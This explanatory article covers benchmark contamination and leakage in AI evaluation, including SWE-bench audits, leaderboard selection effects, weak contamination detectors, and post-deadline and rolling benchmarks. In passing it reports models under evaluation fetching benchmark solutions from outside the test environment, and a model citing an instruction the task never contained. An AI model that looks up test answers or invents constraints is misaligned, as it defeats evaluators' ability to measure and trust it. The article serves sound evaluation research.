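# Testing AI models on data collected after a submission deadline

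## How test questions reach a model before the test

In post-deadline data collection, organisers of a test for artificial intelligence models set a deadline after which no submitted model may change, a step known as the freeze, and then score the models on questions created later. This is meant to keep a model from earning marks on questions that it or its builders already had. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) named the method in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They worked at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine-learning competitions, and one of their examples was the K Prize, a coding contest run this way.

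A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. AI companies quote these scores when they launch a model, and customers use them to decide what to buy. The essay *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that many leaderboards do not deserve that trust and asks for an audit trail behind every one. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them broken but repairable.

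### The held-out test set and the web

Benchmark scores rely on the older idea of a held-out test set. To estimate how a model will do on new cases, a researcher divides the available examples into two parts, trains the model on one and scores it on the other, the test set. In the textbook version, each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and the researcher draws both parts at random from the same distribution D. The error on the test set is then a fair estimate of the error on future examples from D, unless test pairs were also used to fit the model.

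For decades researchers could keep test questions out of training because each of them trained a new model from scratch on the benchmark's training part. Developers of large language models instead train them on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, where benchmarks are also published. Anyone who tests the finished model must work with whatever training data the developer used. Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which no data is supposed to have entered the training, but a benchmark published before that date may well be in the training data.

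Even a model's developer may not know whether the training data included test questions. Sculley and colleagues cite Nectar, a widely used public dataset for training chatbots. Its prompts come from six other collections, and its answers come from various models, each with its own training history. They also report that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of the standard Kaggle test sets.

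Leakage is any route by which a model, or the people tuning it, gains information about a test that they should not have. Contamination is the form of leakage in which test questions, answers or close copies of them are in the training data. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it "over the wire" to a model. By that rule, a single run through a company's API, the interface through which outsiders query a model on the company's own machines, counts as a leak. The rule is cautious, and many tests that break it are probably still clean, but outsiders can rarely tell which.

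### The routes

The simplest way is for the training data to include the test questions themselves. This has happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from public code projects. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, prompted with little more than a task's identification number, reproduced details of the bug report and the official fix word for word, including line numbers. Such training can greatly raise scores. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models Is (Too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) mixed half the questions from four benchmarks into the training data of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 77 percent of those questions correctly after one exposure in training and 93 percent after five, compared with 55 percent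 for a copy trained without them.

Paraphrases also help, but less. In the same experiment, reworded questions brought accuracy to 62 percent after one exposure and 64 percent after five. A developer can train on paraphrases without acting in bad faith. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that a developer may collect reworded test items by accident, or generate training text with another company's contaminated model.

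A model can also learn the answer to a test question from training data that doesn't include the question. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, and its hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added the parameter and wrote in its reasoning that it had been introduced around Django 4.1, which is information from the project's release notes. Removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not have removed those notes, because they are ordinary documentation.

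Information about a test can also reach a model through the people working on it. A team that submits a model, reads the score, adjusts the prompt and submits again learns a little about the test each time, even though it never sees a question. This did surprisingly little harm with older kinds of machine learning. Sculley and colleagues cite studies in which image-recognition models ranked nearly the same on newly gathered pictures as on ImageNet, a test set that thousands of papers had reused, and in which Kaggle's visible leaderboards predicted the ranking on hidden data well. Language models give teams more to adjust. Cruz and Aji (2026) note in *LLM Olympiad*, a proposal for sealed one-time exams, that even the order of the worked examples in a prompt can swing a score.

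A company can go further by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating. Leading up to the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions there.

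If a company enters N equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating, the published figure will be too high on average. Each measured rating r₁, …, r_N is the true rating plus some noise, because the number of votes is limited. For N of two or more, the expected value of max(r₁, …, r_N) is higher than the expected value of any single rating. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, tested this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

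How much this matters is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread that the critics chose arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It added that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. That overlap does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of many runs benefits from noise within the margin of error. If the margins, of roughly 20 points either way, are 95 percent intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Arena's argument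 about new votes is much stronger, because votes cast after the company has chosen a version do not have this bias. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, companies may still test many versions, but a model tested before release keeps a preliminary score until it receives enough votes after release.

Private tests also give companies data, because Arena shares the conversations with them to help improve their models. To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts modelled on the site's traffic, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not carry over to human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment is still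 good evidence that a model can become much better at one style of question without training on the test questions themselves.

Some leaks happen during the test, when a model looks up the answers on the internet or in files it should not have access to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under evaluation had obtained a benchmark's solutions from outside the test environment.

Finally, test data can contain clues to its own answers. Kaggle competitions provide good examples, because entrants will use anything that improves their ranking. In a competition to find signs of extraterrestrial technology in radio-telescope recordings, run with the SETI project Breakthrough Listen, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and had not reset the timestamps, so a file's timestamp revealed its class. The code that made the artificial signals also used 16-bit numbers,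 while the real background used 32-bit numbers, and the resulting minute differences in averages and spreads were enough to separate the classes. In a contest on advertising fraud run with the company TalkingData, someone had sorted the rows so that positive cases came after negative ones with the same timestamp. In the LANL earthquake-prediction contest, the leak came from a research paper that described the test set with summary statistics and a graph, which a few teams found and used. Sculley and colleagues mention no fault in that contest's files.

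### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit found contamination and faulty tests in the same benchmark. Both problems make the score hard to interpret, so they are easy to confuse, but OpenAI investigated them separately and they need different remedies.

Each task in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, is based on a resolved problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code change that resolved it. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. The change succeeds if the hidden tests that failed before the fix now pass and those that passed before still pass. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9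 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identification number, description, official fix and tests, and it had 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model graded how much task-specific information each model revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced an official fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. These results show that there was contamination, but OpenAI did not publish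 how many tasks were affected, so it is unclear how much of any model's score came from it.

The examination of faulty tests covered 138 tasks, or 27.6 percent of the benchmark. These were the tasks that an older model, OpenAI's o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
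|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail of implementation that the description does not specify | 35.5% | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the report never mentions |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, the description covers one, and the tests cover all three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model had trouble with. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks that nobody re-examined.

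Each defect makes the other worse. If a test requires a function name that nobody could guess, a capable model without prior exposure fails, while a model that had the official fix in its training data can pass. OpenAI reports evidence of this, including 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. A gain of a few points near the top of the leaderboard may therefore come from greater exposure. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same kind of probe had found rarer and milder contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

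OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), it estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. The problems this time were faulty tests and misleading or incomplete instructions. Fresher questions would not have helped, because somebody still has to write a fair test for each of them.

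### Checking for contamination afterwards

If outsiders could measure contamination reliably, organisers could keep their old tests and discount the affected scores. A developer can search its own training data for copies of a benchmark, although a search for exact matches misses paraphrases. Everyone else has to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Most methods for this rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it has trained on. They compute a number for each question, such as the average log-probability of its words, and flag the question if the number passes a threshold.

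In 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues tested seven such detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, setting each to wrongly flag 5 percent of clean questions. When the model had trained on exact copies of the test questions five times, the best detector caught about 40 percent of the questions it had trained on. When the model had seen the copies only once, the best detector caught about 12 percent. When the training data held paraphrases instead, no detector caught more than 7.5 percent, compared with the 5 percent that random guessing would have caught.

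Later work has made detection look less promising. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods on models that write out a chain of steps before they answer. They measured the probability that a question from the training data gets a higher detection score than one outside it, so 50 percent is chance. When contamination happened early in training, the best method at first averaged 89 percent, though it requires knowing the training data's distribution, and several methods without that knowledge reached about 73 percent. After reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises and is rewarded for good answers, every type of detector became less accurate, while the models' test scores stayed inflated. When contamination happened at the very end of training, nearly all the methods performed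 close to chance. The contaminated models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, which removed the contrast the detectors depend on.

The experiments on reinforcement learning used deliberately contaminated models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. But reinforcement learning is a normal part of building a reasoning model, so an honest developer could erase evidence of contamination without meaning to. If a probe like OpenAI's gets a model to recite an official fix, the model has almost certainly trained on it, but the probe can miss models that trained on the fix and don't recite it.

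Removing the contaminated questions and scoring the rest doesn't help much either. Dekoninck and colleagues kept half of each benchmark out of the training data, but accuracy on that half still rose from 54 to 64 percent when the model trained on exact copies of the other half. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Whatever the cause, the model's score is no longer comparable with that of a model that never trained on any of the questions. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to show a second score on any cleaner subset. This is a sensible precaution against faulty tests, but it offers only weak protection against contamination.

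### What a test made after the freeze can close

The alternative to detecting leaks is to create the test after submissions are frozen, so that there is nothing to leak. This blocks only some routes. It doesn't prevent lookup, and a long wait makes lookup easier because the answers may be all over the web by the time of scoring. Kaggle deals with that separately by running submissions on isolated machines without network access. A freeze also doesn't limit the number of entries. Cruz and Aji would have each participant commit to a single entry, so that no one is scored on the best of many tries.

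| Leak type | Does a test made after the freeze close it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test items in training data | Fully | The items did not exist when training ended |
| Paraphrases and near copies | Partly | Nobody can have copied the new question, but it may itself resemble older ones, as some recent questions do |
| Published solutions | Fully, if the solution is also new | A frozen model cannot have trained on a later fix; an old fix for a newly reported problem would still leak |
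| Repeated tuning against a visible leaderboard | Partly | Teams cannot tune on the final questions, but they can tune to the source and style of earlier ones |
| Private testing of many variants, with only the best disclosed | Partly | Nobody can pick a winner before the freeze by its score on the new questions; a team with many entries can still publicise its luckiest |
| Lookup of answers during the test | Not at all | Only isolation from the network and from the answer files prevents it |
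| Flaws in the data that reveal the label | Partly | Entrants cannot inspect the new files or read about them beforehand, but a flaw that also runs through the practice data carries over |

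## The case for freezing models first and collecting questions afterwards

Sculley and colleagues argue that people expect a chatbot to handle tasks it was not trained on, whereas researchers used to ask whether an image classifier could label new photographs of the kinds of object it had trained on. They trace this higher standard to common-sense ideas of intelligence, under which repeating a memorised answer does not show that someone can solve the problem. A leaked question is then worse than one that is merely too easy, because it no longer measures the ability being tested. For this reason they rank leakage and contamination as the most serious difficulty in testing generative AI, ahead of the lack of a single correct answer to many prompts.

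### Using each test only once

If a test counts as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model, organisers can rely on it only once and need a steady supply of new ones. Sculley and colleagues propose getting them from competitions, which they define as tasks that have an objective scoring function and that many entrants attempt in parallel within a fixed period. Competition hosts have long had to guard against entrants who would exploit any leak for prize money, and the same precautions work against accidental leaks. Kaggle runs such contests as a business, so its researchers have an interest in this conclusion.

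Newer evidence supports their strict rule about sharing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination has recently worsened and has reached base models, which have had their initial training on text but not the later tuning that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers probed four base models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for items from 20 benchmarks. They sorted the matches by how much of an item the model reproduced: the question alone, the question with its accompanying fields, or all of these plus the answer. A benchmark with no matches may still have been in the training data.

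The same paper describes a run in which the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro worked on a task about radioactivity in food. The model considered an extra correction and identified a physical reason for it, but did not apply it on the ground that its instructions forbade it. The task contained no such instruction, and the model's answer fell inside the hidden range of accepted values. The model may have invented the instruction, as models sometimes do, but it is at least as likely that it had seen some version of the task before.

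The rule against sharing conflicts with good scientific practice, in which researchers normally publish their test data so that others can repeat the measurement. Sculley and colleagues would put robustness before reproducibility. A result is reproducible if someone else can rerun the same test and get the same score, and it is robust if it holds up on new data. It is hard to have both with language models, because publishing a test makes the scores of all later models doubtful. Anyone may be able to reproduce a score of 80 percent on contaminated questions, but a customer can learn little from it about how the model will do on next month's work.

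Freezing models first makes it harder to compare later models with the original entrants. If a team finishes a better model a year after a competition, it can't fairly compare that model with the winner on the old questions, which have been public for most of that year. The team would have to run both models on new questions, which requires a working copy of the winner. As long as a copy survives, other researchers can also rerun the original test, because publishing the questions doesn't change weights that were already fixed. Post-deadline data collection therefore reduces reproducibility less than it may seem to.

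Sculley and colleagues also want organisers to score many entries at once. Results on an ordinary benchmark arrive over several years, so a team that publishes in the third year can learn from three years of other people's papers, error analyses and scores. In a competition, everyone gets the same new questions at the same time, so the comparison between entries is fair even if the questions turn out to be unusually hard and every score is low. But the organisers couldn't use those low scores to measure progress since an earlier test with easier questions.

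### Three structures that leave little to leak

Sculley and colleagues describe three ways to set up a competition so that entrants cannot have seen the answers. The setups differ in what already exists at the deadline.

With prospective ground truth, the organisers publish the questions before the deadline, when nobody yet knows the answers. In CAFA, for example, a contest in predicting what proteins do, the answers come from later laboratory work. Entrants can submit predictions instead of a model, so they can use any model, including one that only its owner can run, and nobody has to preserve it. But this works only for questions that later events or experiments will settle, which rules out most of what people ask chatbots to do.

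Organisers can instead use a sealed test, as in the AI Mathematical Olympiad contests. Specialists write new problems, and the organisers keep them secret until they have run the entries. The organisers have the answers from the start, so they can score the entries immediately, and they can choose exactly which skills to test. But the problems could leak through any author, reviewer or administrator, any computer that handles them, or any model used to check them.

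In post-deadline data collection, neither the questions nor the answers exist when entries close, so nobody, including the organisers, can leak, buy or steal the test before then. However, the organisers must keep every entry working until they have the questions, and they need a source that will keep producing suitable questions independently of the contest.

| Structure | Questions at the deadline | Answers at the deadline | What entrants hand in | What the organisers must protect |
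|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective ground truth | Public | Nobody knows them | Predictions | The record of what each entrant predicted |
| Sealed test | Secret | The organisers know them | A model | The secrecy of the test until scoring ends |
| Post-deadline data collection | Do not exist | Do not exist | A model | The frozen entries, and their isolation during scoring |

### The procedure

The organisers first publish rules covering the deadline, the source of the future questions, the scoring formula, the hardware on which entries will run and the time limit. Entrants also receive practice data, usually older questions from the same source. The organisers should decide at this stage how they will select and discard questions. If they decide after the entries are in, they may favour one entry, perhaps unintentionally.

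Most contests have a provisional leaderboard so that entrants can see how they are doing while the contest is open. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how to run contests in that field, describes Kaggle's usual arrangement. Kaggle divides the test data into a public portion, which it uses for the live scores, and a private portion, whose scores it reveals only at the end. This is meant to stop entrants from working out the answers through repeated submissions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that developers can overfit to a test by submitting repeatedly, even if they never see it.

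Entrants can use leaderboard scores to infer a test's answers. Suppose that a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the leaderboard reports exact scores. An entrant submits 200 lists of random answers. A little under half score above 50, and these average about 54. The entrant keeps only these lists and answers each question the way most of them did. Each list has about a 54 percent chance of being right on any given question, and the majority of about 90 such independent votes is right about 80 percent of the time. The final list therefore scores about 80, even though the entrant has not read any of the questions.

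Real entrants are rarely this crude, and platforms limit how often they can submit, but entrants still accumulate information about a test that stays in use. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. New questions remove the benefit of that information. On 100 questions written after the freeze, the entrant's list would again score about 50.

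The freeze has to cover everything that affects the answers, which means the weights, the code around the model, the prompts, the settings and any reference files. An entrant who could still edit the prompt after the deadline could add new information to it, and a model that consults an outside service depends on something the organisers haven't frozen.

Then the collection window opens, and the organisers gather whatever the source produces, so they have less control over the test than an exam's author would. If the questions are software bugs, a bug is usable only after a programmer has fixed it. In a 13-week window, a bug reported on the first day can take three months to fix and still count, but one reported in the final week must be fixed within days. The test will therefore over-represent bugs that programmers fix quickly, which may also be easier ones.

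The organisers have to filter this raw material to remove duplicates, questions without a reliable answer, and questions whose text gives away the answer. They also have to remove unfair questions, such as the SWE-bench tasks whose tests required a function name that wasn't in the description. It is best to finish filtering before anyone sees the entries' answers, because the organisers may be tempted to drop a question that looks broken once a favoured entry has failed it.

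The organisers score every entry on the same kind of machine, which makes the limits fair, and without a network connection, which keeps entries from looking up answers. Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team* explains how hard this is in an open setting. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's text interface. The team wanted to admit any agent but found no good way to count the steps of an arbitrary one, so they stop each task after a fixed time. An agent that runs on slow hardware or waits for a slow API is then more likely to run out of time. The team also had to leave the internet connected, because most agents need it to reach their language model. A contest that supplies the machines and requires entrants to hand over the model avoids both problems, but it has to exclude everyone who won't or can't hand one over.

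Finally, the organisers release the results, preferably with the questions, answers and scoring code. Cruz and Aji want the same for their sealed exams, so that outsiders can audit them. Once the questions are public, they can serve as practice data for another round, but the next test has to use questions from a new window.

The procedure requires every test item to have come into being after the freeze. If F is the moment of the freeze, T an entry's training cutoff and c the moment an item came into being, then T ≤ F < c must hold for every entry and every item. The best argument for the method is that T ≤ F is true of any frozen model, whatever its developer says about T. Organisers therefore do not have to trust a stated cutoff, search training data that they can't see, or rely on contamination detectors that often fail.

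Both the question and its answer must be created after the models are frozen. A posting date after the freeze is evidence of this but not proof, because either could have existed before somebody posted it. For example, an entrant in a bug-fixing contest could find bugs before the deadline, train a model on the fixes, and report the bugs once the collection window had opened. The scheme would hardly be worth the effort, since the organisers would be unlikely to pick those particular bugs.

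### The K Prize

In December 2024, Andy Konwinski announced a contest of this kind, the K Prize, at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, offered $1 million for an open-source AI that could solve 90 percent of the problems in a new version of SWE-bench. Two of SWE-bench's creators, Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, joined him on stage, as did D. Sculley, the head of Kaggle and first author of the position paper. Kaggle was a partner in the K Prize, which the paper cites as an example.

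Konwinski wanted to measure how well AI models program when they can't cheat, and to set an example of better benchmarking. He argued that keeping SWE-bench's questions secret would not have been enough, because they come from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and most models train on those projects. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified later supported his concern.

Konwinski funded the prize himself, Albergotti reported in *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (2024). The best entry would get at least $50,000 even if it scored far below 90 percent, and the total could range from $100,000 to $1,225,000 depending on the scores. Alex Shaw of the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that Konwinski founded, said in the interview with Snorkel AI that the contest took three months to build. The team adapted SWE-bench's software for collecting problems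 and set up the scoring on Kaggle's machines.

Entrants could use only open-source code and open-weight models. Konwinski said the rule reflected his enthusiasm for open source, where people build on one another's work, and he told Albergotti that he hoped to attract small, independent developers. The rule also made the freeze enforceable, because Kaggle could keep an exact copy of each entry and run it offline months later.

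Kaggle supplied only four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and roughly four to six minutes per problem. Together the processors have 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of somewhat under 48 billion parameters at the usual two bytes per parameter, or a larger one in compressed form. The contest also excluded closed models, including the strongest of the time. It could therefore test only small open models working under tight limits, so Albergotti's claim that it should provide the most accurate assessment yet of how well AI models can code could hold only under those conditions.

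Entries closed on 12 March 2025. Konwinski wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams had taken part, that his team would begin collecting the test set, and that he would announce the first winners on 11 June. That left 91 days for collecting, filtering and scoring. The result came on 24 July, about six weeks late and 134 days after entries closed.

The organisers scored each problem as SWE-bench does, with the tests from the human programmer's fix, and used only problems reported after 12 March. Konwinski's announcement, reproduced in ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*, named the winner as Eduardo, "a solo builder from Brazil", whose entry had correctly closed 9 of 120 issues. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade received $50,000 and would have needed to close 108 issues to win the $1 million prize.

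The 7.5 percent is the share of problems solved. It may differ from the entry's leaderboard score, because a contest can deduct points for wrong changes, and Konwinski's announcement does not give the scoring formula. It is also imprecise, because there were only 120 problems. Treating them as a random sample of similar problems gives a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 14 percent.

The winner of a large contest is also likely to have been lucky. If all 616 entries had been equally good, each able to solve 3 percent of such problems in the long run, each would have had about a 1 percent chance of solving 9 or more out of 120. About six would then have at least matched the winning result by luck. Scoring hundreds of entries on a small test therefore tends to overstate how good the top entry is, even when nothing has leaked. The real entries surely differed in quality, and this calculation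 doesn't show that Andrade's was no better than the rest. The simplest remedy is a larger test. Another is to run the few best entries again on a second batch of new problems, which takes little extra work once the models are frozen and the software for collecting problems exists.

Some reports read too much into the score. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* stated that "top AI models" had solved just 7.5 percent of the tasks, although the top models had not been eligible. Konwinski told reporters that the results would have been different if the big laboratories had entered their largest models. He liked that the limits favoured smaller models, but he also called a best score below 10 percent a reality check on the hype about AI. Those two remarks don't fit together well, because a contest that leaves out the strongest systems can't show what AI in general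 is unable to do. The K Prize's single result also can't show how much of the low score was due to the new questions.

The K Prize seems to have had no second round. When the first one closed, Konwinski wrote that work on the next phase had already begun, and the offer of $1 million still stood in July 2025. The list of posts on his website, which runs to July 2026, has nothing about the prize after March 2025. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the July 2025 result, but no announcement, deadline or winner of a later round has turned up elsewhere. Shaw described the K Prize as a continually updating version of SWE-bench, but it produced only one test, and his team moved on to Terminal-Bench, which grew out of the same work. One round is enough to rank the entries, but it can't show whether models are improving. An organiser who wants to know that has to collect, filter and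 score new data each time.

### The WSDM Cup and the LMSYS contest

The K Prize had to wait for programmers to fix bugs, but the 2025 WSDM Cup, which closed five weeks earlier, used a source that supplies questions and answers at almost the same time. WSDM, an academic conference on web search and data mining, ran the contest with Kaggle and LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena. It opened on 18 November 2024 and closed on 3 February 2025, with $50,000 in prizes.

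Entrants built auto-raters, models that predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Developers use them as a cheap substitute for human judges. WSDM asked for raters that work in many languages and reflect what people really prefer. The training data came from conversations and votes on Chatbot Arena. For the final ranking, Kaggle used conversations held after the deadline.

This source suits the method well. The prompt, the answers and the vote are all produced within minutes of one another, and the visitor's vote is by definition the correct answer, so the organisers don't have to wait for a solution or find experts to write one. A rater frozen before the vote was cast can't have memorised it. However, two visitors may vote differently on the same pair of answers, so even a perfect rater would score well below 100 percent.

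The later conversations can also differ from the practice data for reasons unrelated to leakage, because new chatbots join the site and visitors ask about new things. A rater that had learned that people like one chatbot's style would do worse after a chatbot with a different style replaced it. This is a realistic test for many purposes, because developers want to use auto-raters on the next generation of chatbots. But a fall in accuracy between the practice data and the final test would then have at least two possible causes, this drift and earlier overfitting.

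Comparing the provisional and final results would show how much the new data changed the rankings, but no such comparison seems to have been published for the WSDM Cup. LMSYS held a closely related contest on Kaggle in 2024, also on predicting votes in Chatbot Arena. In *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, Golubev, a participant who works on language models at the cloud company Nebius, recalls "a significant shake-up" in the final ranking that dropped his team to 33rd place. He adds that other Kaggle contests have had worse ones.

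Such a shake-up is weak evidence of overfitting, since rankings move a lot by chance when the leading entries are close together. If two equally good raters disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and exactly one of them is right each time with equal probability, the difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. If 30 teams lie within that distance of one another, a new test will reshuffle them even if none has tuned its model to the old one. Organisers could separate overfitting from chance and drift by publishing every team's provisional score, final score and number of submissions. Overfitting to the leaderboard should lower the final scores of frequent submitters more, whereas chance and drift should affect teams that submitted twice about as much as teams that submitted two hundred times.

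## The case for rolling benchmarks built from dated questions

Supporters of rolling benchmarks think a shared deadline is unnecessary. They keep adding questions, record the date each one appeared, and score a model only on questions newer than its training cutoff. In the notation used above, the rule no longer includes the freeze F and becomes T < c for each pair of model and question. Every model can have its own T, so organisers can test a new model the week it comes out, and its owner doesn't have to hand over a copy.

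### GPT-4's cutoff as a natural experiment

In March 2023 the engineer Horace He posted a small test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones, all of them among the site's easiest. The sample was very small, and the recent problems might have been harder. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training-data cutoff for both GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. This gave the researchers a natural experiment, because the cutoff divided the problems into earlier and later groups without anyone having planned it.

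The study used 8,116 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of them newer than the cutoff, and 837 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. For each problem, the researchers counted how often its name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If a model answers from memory, it should do better on problems that people have copied more often, but only if the copies existed before the cutoff. If the newer problems are merely harder, popularity should matter about as much after the cutoff as before it.

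Codeforces checks a program by running it on a set of test cases. The researchers fitted a regression of this form:

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

For GPT-4 on the older Codeforces problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub presence multiplied the odds that the model's program passed a test case by 1.045, with a 95 percent interval of 1.039 to 1.051. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 51 percent. On the newer problems the multiplier was 1.000, with an interval of 0.986 to 1.014. This small effect therefore disappeared at the cutoff, as the memory explanation predicts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the multiplier fell only from 1.025 to 1.014, and the intervals overlap, so the evidence is much weaker. All these intervals are probably too narrow, because a binomial regression treats test cases as independent, but a wrong program often fails many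 of them at once.

On Project Euler, the models had to state the final number without running code. GPT-4's odds multiplier on older puzzles was 1.478, which raises a 50 percent chance to about 60 percent. Neither model solved any puzzle from after the cutoff.

Roberts and colleagues warned that some unmeasured factor might affect both a model's exposure to a problem and its success. They also noted that OpenAI had acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff. They urged other researchers to release benchmark questions in stages rather than all at once. Three of them, Manley Roberts, Colin White and Samuel Dooley, later helped build LiveBench, one of the best-known rolling benchmarks.

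### Gathering and dating the questions

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the cutoff rule most directly. It collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, along with the date of each contest. It leaves out problems with images, problems with several correct answers and the very hardest ones. By May 2024 it had 511 problems, with an average of 17 tests each. LeetCode doesn't publish its hidden tests, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote programs to generate test inputs for the LeetCode problems. The wording of the problems needed less work because thousands of contestants had already tried to solve them.

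Visitors to the LiveCodeBench website choose a period and see how each model did on problems from that period. A fair comparison between models has to start after the latest of their cutoffs, which leaves fewer problems. Jain and colleagues started theirs in September 2023, when DeepSeek released its coding models, which left 349 of the 511 problems.

The dates also revealed probable contamination. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60 percent of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems released after its cutoff. Jain and colleagues saw no comparable drop for GPT-4-Turbo or the Claude 3 models, so harder problems can't fully explain the declines. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level for every model.

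*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis as well as code, and includes only questions whose answers a program can check. Some questions use recent material. In one task, the organisers put typing errors into the abstract of a new scientific paper and ask the model to correct them. In another, they shuffle the sentences of a new film's plot summary and ask for the original order. For other questions, a program generates new logic puzzles of existing types.

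The organisers planned to replace a sixth of the 1,000 questions every month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test would be replaced in about six months. They keep new questions private for the first month. However, every model gets the same questions, whatever its cutoff. If a sixth of the questions come from each of the last six months, a model with a cutoff three months ago could have trained on about half of them. Because the organisers retire easy tasks first, an unchanged model's score may fall from one update to the next. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record results, uses a recent version of the leaderboard, with 58 models and 21 datasets in seven categories.

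Real software bugs are harder to collect than contest problems, because each project needs its own installation. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius automated the work in *SWE-rebench*. They began with about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to problem reports, from more than 30,000 Python projects on GitHub. They kept only accepted changes that resolved a single report, altered no more than 15 files and came with tests, which left about 153,400. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions. In 31 percent of the projects, these worked for at least one task. The software kept a task only if at least one test failed without the programmer's fix and all the failing tests passed with it. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects.

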